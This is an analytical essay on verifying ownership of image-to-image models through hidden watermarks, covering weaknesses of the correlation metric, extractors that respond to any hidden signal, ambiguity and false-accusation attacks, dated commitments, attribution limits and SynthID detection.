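NC can also report a match when the extractor has found nothing. Take a black-and-white logo in which a share $p$ of the $N$ pixels is white, with white stored as 1 and black as 0. If the extractor returns a plain white picture, the sum of products is $pN$ and the lengths of the two vectors are $\sqrt{N}$ and $\sqrt{pN}$, so

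$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{pN}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{pN}} = \sqrt{p}.$$

A white blank therefore passes the 0.95 threshold whenever more than 90.25% of the logo is white, and passes 0.96 above 92.16%. (If the software stores black as −1, the score is $2p - 1$, and the logo has to be more than 97.5% white to pass 0.95.)

Whether this matters depends on the colour of the blank image. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* defines it as all white. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper calls it a "constant blank image" without naming the colour, but Chen and colleagues, who use a black image, say Zhang's was white.

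One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments falls within the risky range. They tested logos of different sizes on X-rays and filled the space around the smaller ones with white. A logo 32 pixels wide covers 1/64 of a 256-pixel image, so at least 98.4% of the padded mark is white, and a white blank would score at least 0.992. With a logo 64 pixels wide, the blank would score at least 0.968. The reported 100% success rate by NC therefore proves nothing at these two sizes if the blank was white. The average NC of 0.9999 is better evidence, because a white blank would score that high only if almost the entire mark were white.

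A black blank avoids the problem only if every pixel is exactly zero. NC does not depend on overall brightness, so a uniform grey of 1 out of 255 scores the same $\sqrt{p}$ as pure white.

A simple repair is to subtract each picture's average before comparing them:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \hat{w} - \bar{\hat{w}},\; w - \bar{w} \rangle}{\lVert \hat{w} - \bar{\hat{w}} \rVert \, \lVert w - \bar{w} \rVert}.$$

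$w$ is the true mark, $\hat{w}$ is the extracted one, and the bars denote averages. A uniform image gives 0/0, which the owner can define as no match, and a blank image with a little random noise scores near 0. The measure ignores contrast, so a barely visible logo can score close to 1. This helps to find faint marks in copies, but it also counts faint false marks as matches.

### An extractor that responds to any hidden picture

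An extractor makes a more serious error when it returns a clear logo from an image that never carried it. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned extractor returned the owner's logo, at lower quality, from images that only the copier's embedder had marked.

This could happen because of the images used in surrogate-output training. The first four rows of the table are the original training set, and Chen and colleagues added the last two.

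| Image | Hidden picture | Made by a surrogate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's input | None | No | Blank |
| Unmarked output | None | No | Blank |
| Marked output | Owner's | No | Logo |
| Output of a marked surrogate | Owner's | Yes | Logo |
| Output of an unmarked surrogate | None | Yes | Blank |
| Image marked only by the overwriter | Another picture | No | Blank |

In the original set, the correct output for every image with hidden content is the logo. An extractor can get all four rows right by returning the logo whenever it detects hidden content, whatever that content is.

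An extractor that returns the owner's logo from images containing only someone else's watermark could lead to a false accusation against a competitor that had watermarked its own images. It would also return the logo from overwritten images, so the method would appear to withstand overwriting, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A high success rate on overwritten images is therefore good evidence that the method withstands overwriting only if the extractor also returns a blank for images that contain only the other watermark.

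Their first remedy was to add the outputs of an unmarked surrogate. They report that this "successfully mitigates this problem" but give no figures. Its success is a little surprising, because these images contain no hidden picture, so an extractor that returns the logo whenever anything is hidden would already handle them correctly. Perhaps the extractor was responding to excess fine detail, which unmarked surrogates also produce. The last row of the table, which they added when training against overwriting, directly excludes the faulty rule. Zhang and colleagues included a similar requirement in their own overwriting defence.

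Even the full set covers only one overwriter and one kind of unmarked surrogate. Before accusing anyone, an owner would want to test the extractor on models from unrelated developers, including some who embed their own watermarks by other methods.

### Two parties with two marks

After an overwriting attack, the owner and the copier may each be able to extract a mark from the same image. Zhang and colleagues concede that their defence doesn't settle whose claim is valid and that a separate protocol has to do so.

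The problem is older than neural watermarks. An IBM research report, *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships?*, introduced it as the ambiguity attack. *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1998) showed that in some applications watermarks alone can't establish who owns an image.

The attack is easiest to see with a mark that the owner adds to a picture. Say the owner's original is $I$ and the published image is $I' = I + w$. The attacker invents a pattern $v$, subtracts it from the published image, and presents the result, $J = I' - v$, as the true original. The published image now equals $J + v$, just as it equals $I + w$. Comparing the two supposed originals doesn't help, because

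$$I - J = v - w.$$

The attacker can find $v$ in the owner's original, and the owner can find $w$ in the attacker's.

With neural watermarks, a copier may not even need a fake original, because they could train a new extractor to return their own logo from the service's marked images and a blank from clean photographs. The new extractor would respond to the owner's mark, so the copier wouldn't have to alter the images. Extracting a logo therefore proves little unless the extractor existed before the dispute. The copier may also be able to make the owner's own extractor return a forged picture, as An and colleagues did.

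### What a dated record settles

Adelsbach and Sadeghi, in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, recommend timestamps for such deadlocks. If both parties can show a valid mark, the older timestamp wins. Liu and colleagues use the same idea in their procedure for models. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment with a trusted date. This commitment is a short code that conceals the files it was computed from but prevents the owner from substituting different files later. In a dispute, the judge checks that the files match the owner's commitment and that this commitment predates any made by the suspect.

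For an image watermark, the commitment should cover the logo, the embedder and the extractor. Any mark or extractor that a copier made from the service's images would then have a later date.

This conflicts with one of the owner's main advantages, the freedom to retrain the extractor after an attack. A retrained extractor may be newer than the suspect model, so the suspect could object that the owner trained it to return the logo from the suspect's own images. To answer this, the owner could give the training procedure to a neutral party, who would retrain the extractor without seeing the suspect's images and then test it on them.

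Even with a date, a watermark also needs a low false-alarm rate. Adelsbach and Sadeghi warn that if marks often match by chance, an attacker can keep trying keys until one works. Zhang and colleagues' coloured edges allow only 2,048 distinct messages, and the owner chooses the colour by hashing a company's details. A false claimant could hash slightly different descriptions until one produced the right colour, which would take about 2,000 attempts on average. An early registration would stop this because the claimant would have to pick the colour before seeing the owner's.

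Somebody also has to keep the records and run the tests. Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, compare two arrangements. A central notary is simple, but only those who recognise its authority will accept its decisions, and a compromised notary would endanger every case. Having many independent agents run the check and vote avoids relying on a single party, but it exposes the evidence, which anyone who sees it can use to remove that watermark from a stolen model. The paper calls this a spoil attack and suggests embedding several marks and revealing only one per dispute. For image watermarks, a private judge seems safer, because a published extractor would give attackers exact gradients for training a remover.

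*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also proposes private verification and links the watermark to a person. The owner signs a message with a private key, and the signature determines the watermark's pattern. A trusted authority first checks the signature, then looks for the pattern in the suspect model. A rival who discovers the pattern can't produce a signature that matches it.

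The winner may still not be the rightful owner. Adelsbach and Sadeghi note that the procedure only ranks the claims before the judge. Someone with an older claim may not have taken part, and the loser could refuse to pay compensation by arguing that the winner cheated too.

### Accusers who prepare a misleading test

Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can register false evidence before an honest developer's model exists, so comparing dates doesn't protect the developer. The false evidence consists of adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The same changes often fool other classifiers trained for the same task, so an accuser can register these pictures as secret triggers and later present the shared mistakes as proof of copying.

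In the tests, the accuser changed each pixel by at most 16 levels and strengthened the effect by training between two and ten extra models. Preparing 100 triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train those models. On CIFAR-10, an independent classifier with a different architecture and different training data gave the prearranged answer to 94.3% of the triggers for one scheme, where the strictest threshold was 48%. Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, gave the prearranged answer to 68.4% of the triggers, where the strictest threshold was 59%. With the averaged threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against methods that identify a model by its natural behaviour instead of an embedded mark.

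These experiments concern classifiers, but image watermarks might be even easier to abuse, because the accuser trains the extractor. When Zhang and colleagues left out the clean term, their extractor produced false watermarks from every kind of unmarked image. An accuser could deliberately train an extractor to return the logo from the output of any good deraining network, then register that extractor years before making an accusation.

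In the best safeguard Liu and colleagues propose, the judge trains several independent models and runs the accuser's test on them. If the test identifies them all as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. The accuser must not know these models in advance. An accuser who could file many claims might learn enough about the models to design a test that doesn't flag them, so the judge should limit claims or charge for them.

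This safeguard depends on the dated record, which forces the accuser to prepare the test before the victim's model exists. Such a test must work on models in general, so it will probably flag the judge's independent models too. Without a date, the accuser could study the victim's model first and build a test that flags only that model. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

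### Who did the copying, and whether they were allowed to

If the extractor is reliable, the watermark was registered early, and the judge finds no watermark in any of the independent models, an extracted watermark shows that the suspect model probably learned from marked images, but not who obtained those images.

A developer could train on the owner's watermarked images by accident. If many of the rain-free photographs in a deraining dataset came from people who had cleaned them with the owner's service and posted them online, the training targets would carry the mark even though the developer had never used the service. Many of the targets would have to be marked, but in Zhang and colleagues' mixing test the mark survived when only half of the training pairs carried it. A company may also have bought its model from a contractor, or the model may be a copy of another copy.

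The source of an extracted mark can also be uncertain. The same method can mark datasets and conventional algorithms, so an owner who puts one logo on everything couldn't tell which product someone had copied. A match also doesn't distinguish a copied model from a reseller that forwards customers' pictures to the owner's service and returns the results. The earlier version of the extractor, not yet trained on surrogate outputs, might help here. It detected the mark in all of the service's own images but rarely in a copy's, so a clear detection would point to reselling.

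The owner could narrow the search by giving each customer a different mark. *DAWN* (2019) does this for classifiers, registering one watermark for each customer on a dated public board. An image service could give each customer a different logo, although Zhang and colleagues' marks became more visible when several logos shared one embedder. A copier with several accounts would mix the marks and weaken each one. Even a clear match would identify only the account, and its holder may have passed the images on to someone else.

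An extracted watermark can't show whether a model's developer had permission to train on the images. The owner may have licensed them for that use. Some services forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but a developer who found the images online may never have accepted those terms. Chen and colleagues say that watermarks can serve as evidence in legal proceedings, but give no example involving a copied model. A match might at least justify the cost of starting proceedings, in which the owner could seek the developer's training data and compare it with the service's query records.

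### Hidden watermarks in commercial services

SynthID uses hidden watermarks on a large scale, though for a different purpose. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a family of Google DeepMind systems that mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text. A matching detector is meant to find the mark even after someone crops, compresses or screenshots the file. *SynthID* (Maldita.es, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Kakao among the companies whose AI content the system identifies.

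Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. It covered four companies at launch, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that it will work with Apple's models "soon". A match is evidence that a picture came from one of the covered tools. Rijo notes that the absence of a match doesn't prove that a person made the picture.

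Using SynthID against copying would require separate evidence that models trained on watermarked pictures reproduce the watermark. Surviving a screenshot doesn't show this, and some of the watermarks that Meintz and colleagues tested did not pass into a second model.

An over-general extractor responds to any hidden signal, not only the owner's watermark. As more ordinary AI pictures carry such marks, it could lead to false accusations against many more innocent developers.

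Google also bars bulk queries to the detector. This hinders attackers who would use its results to remove the mark, but also anyone trying to test hundreds of images from a suspect model.
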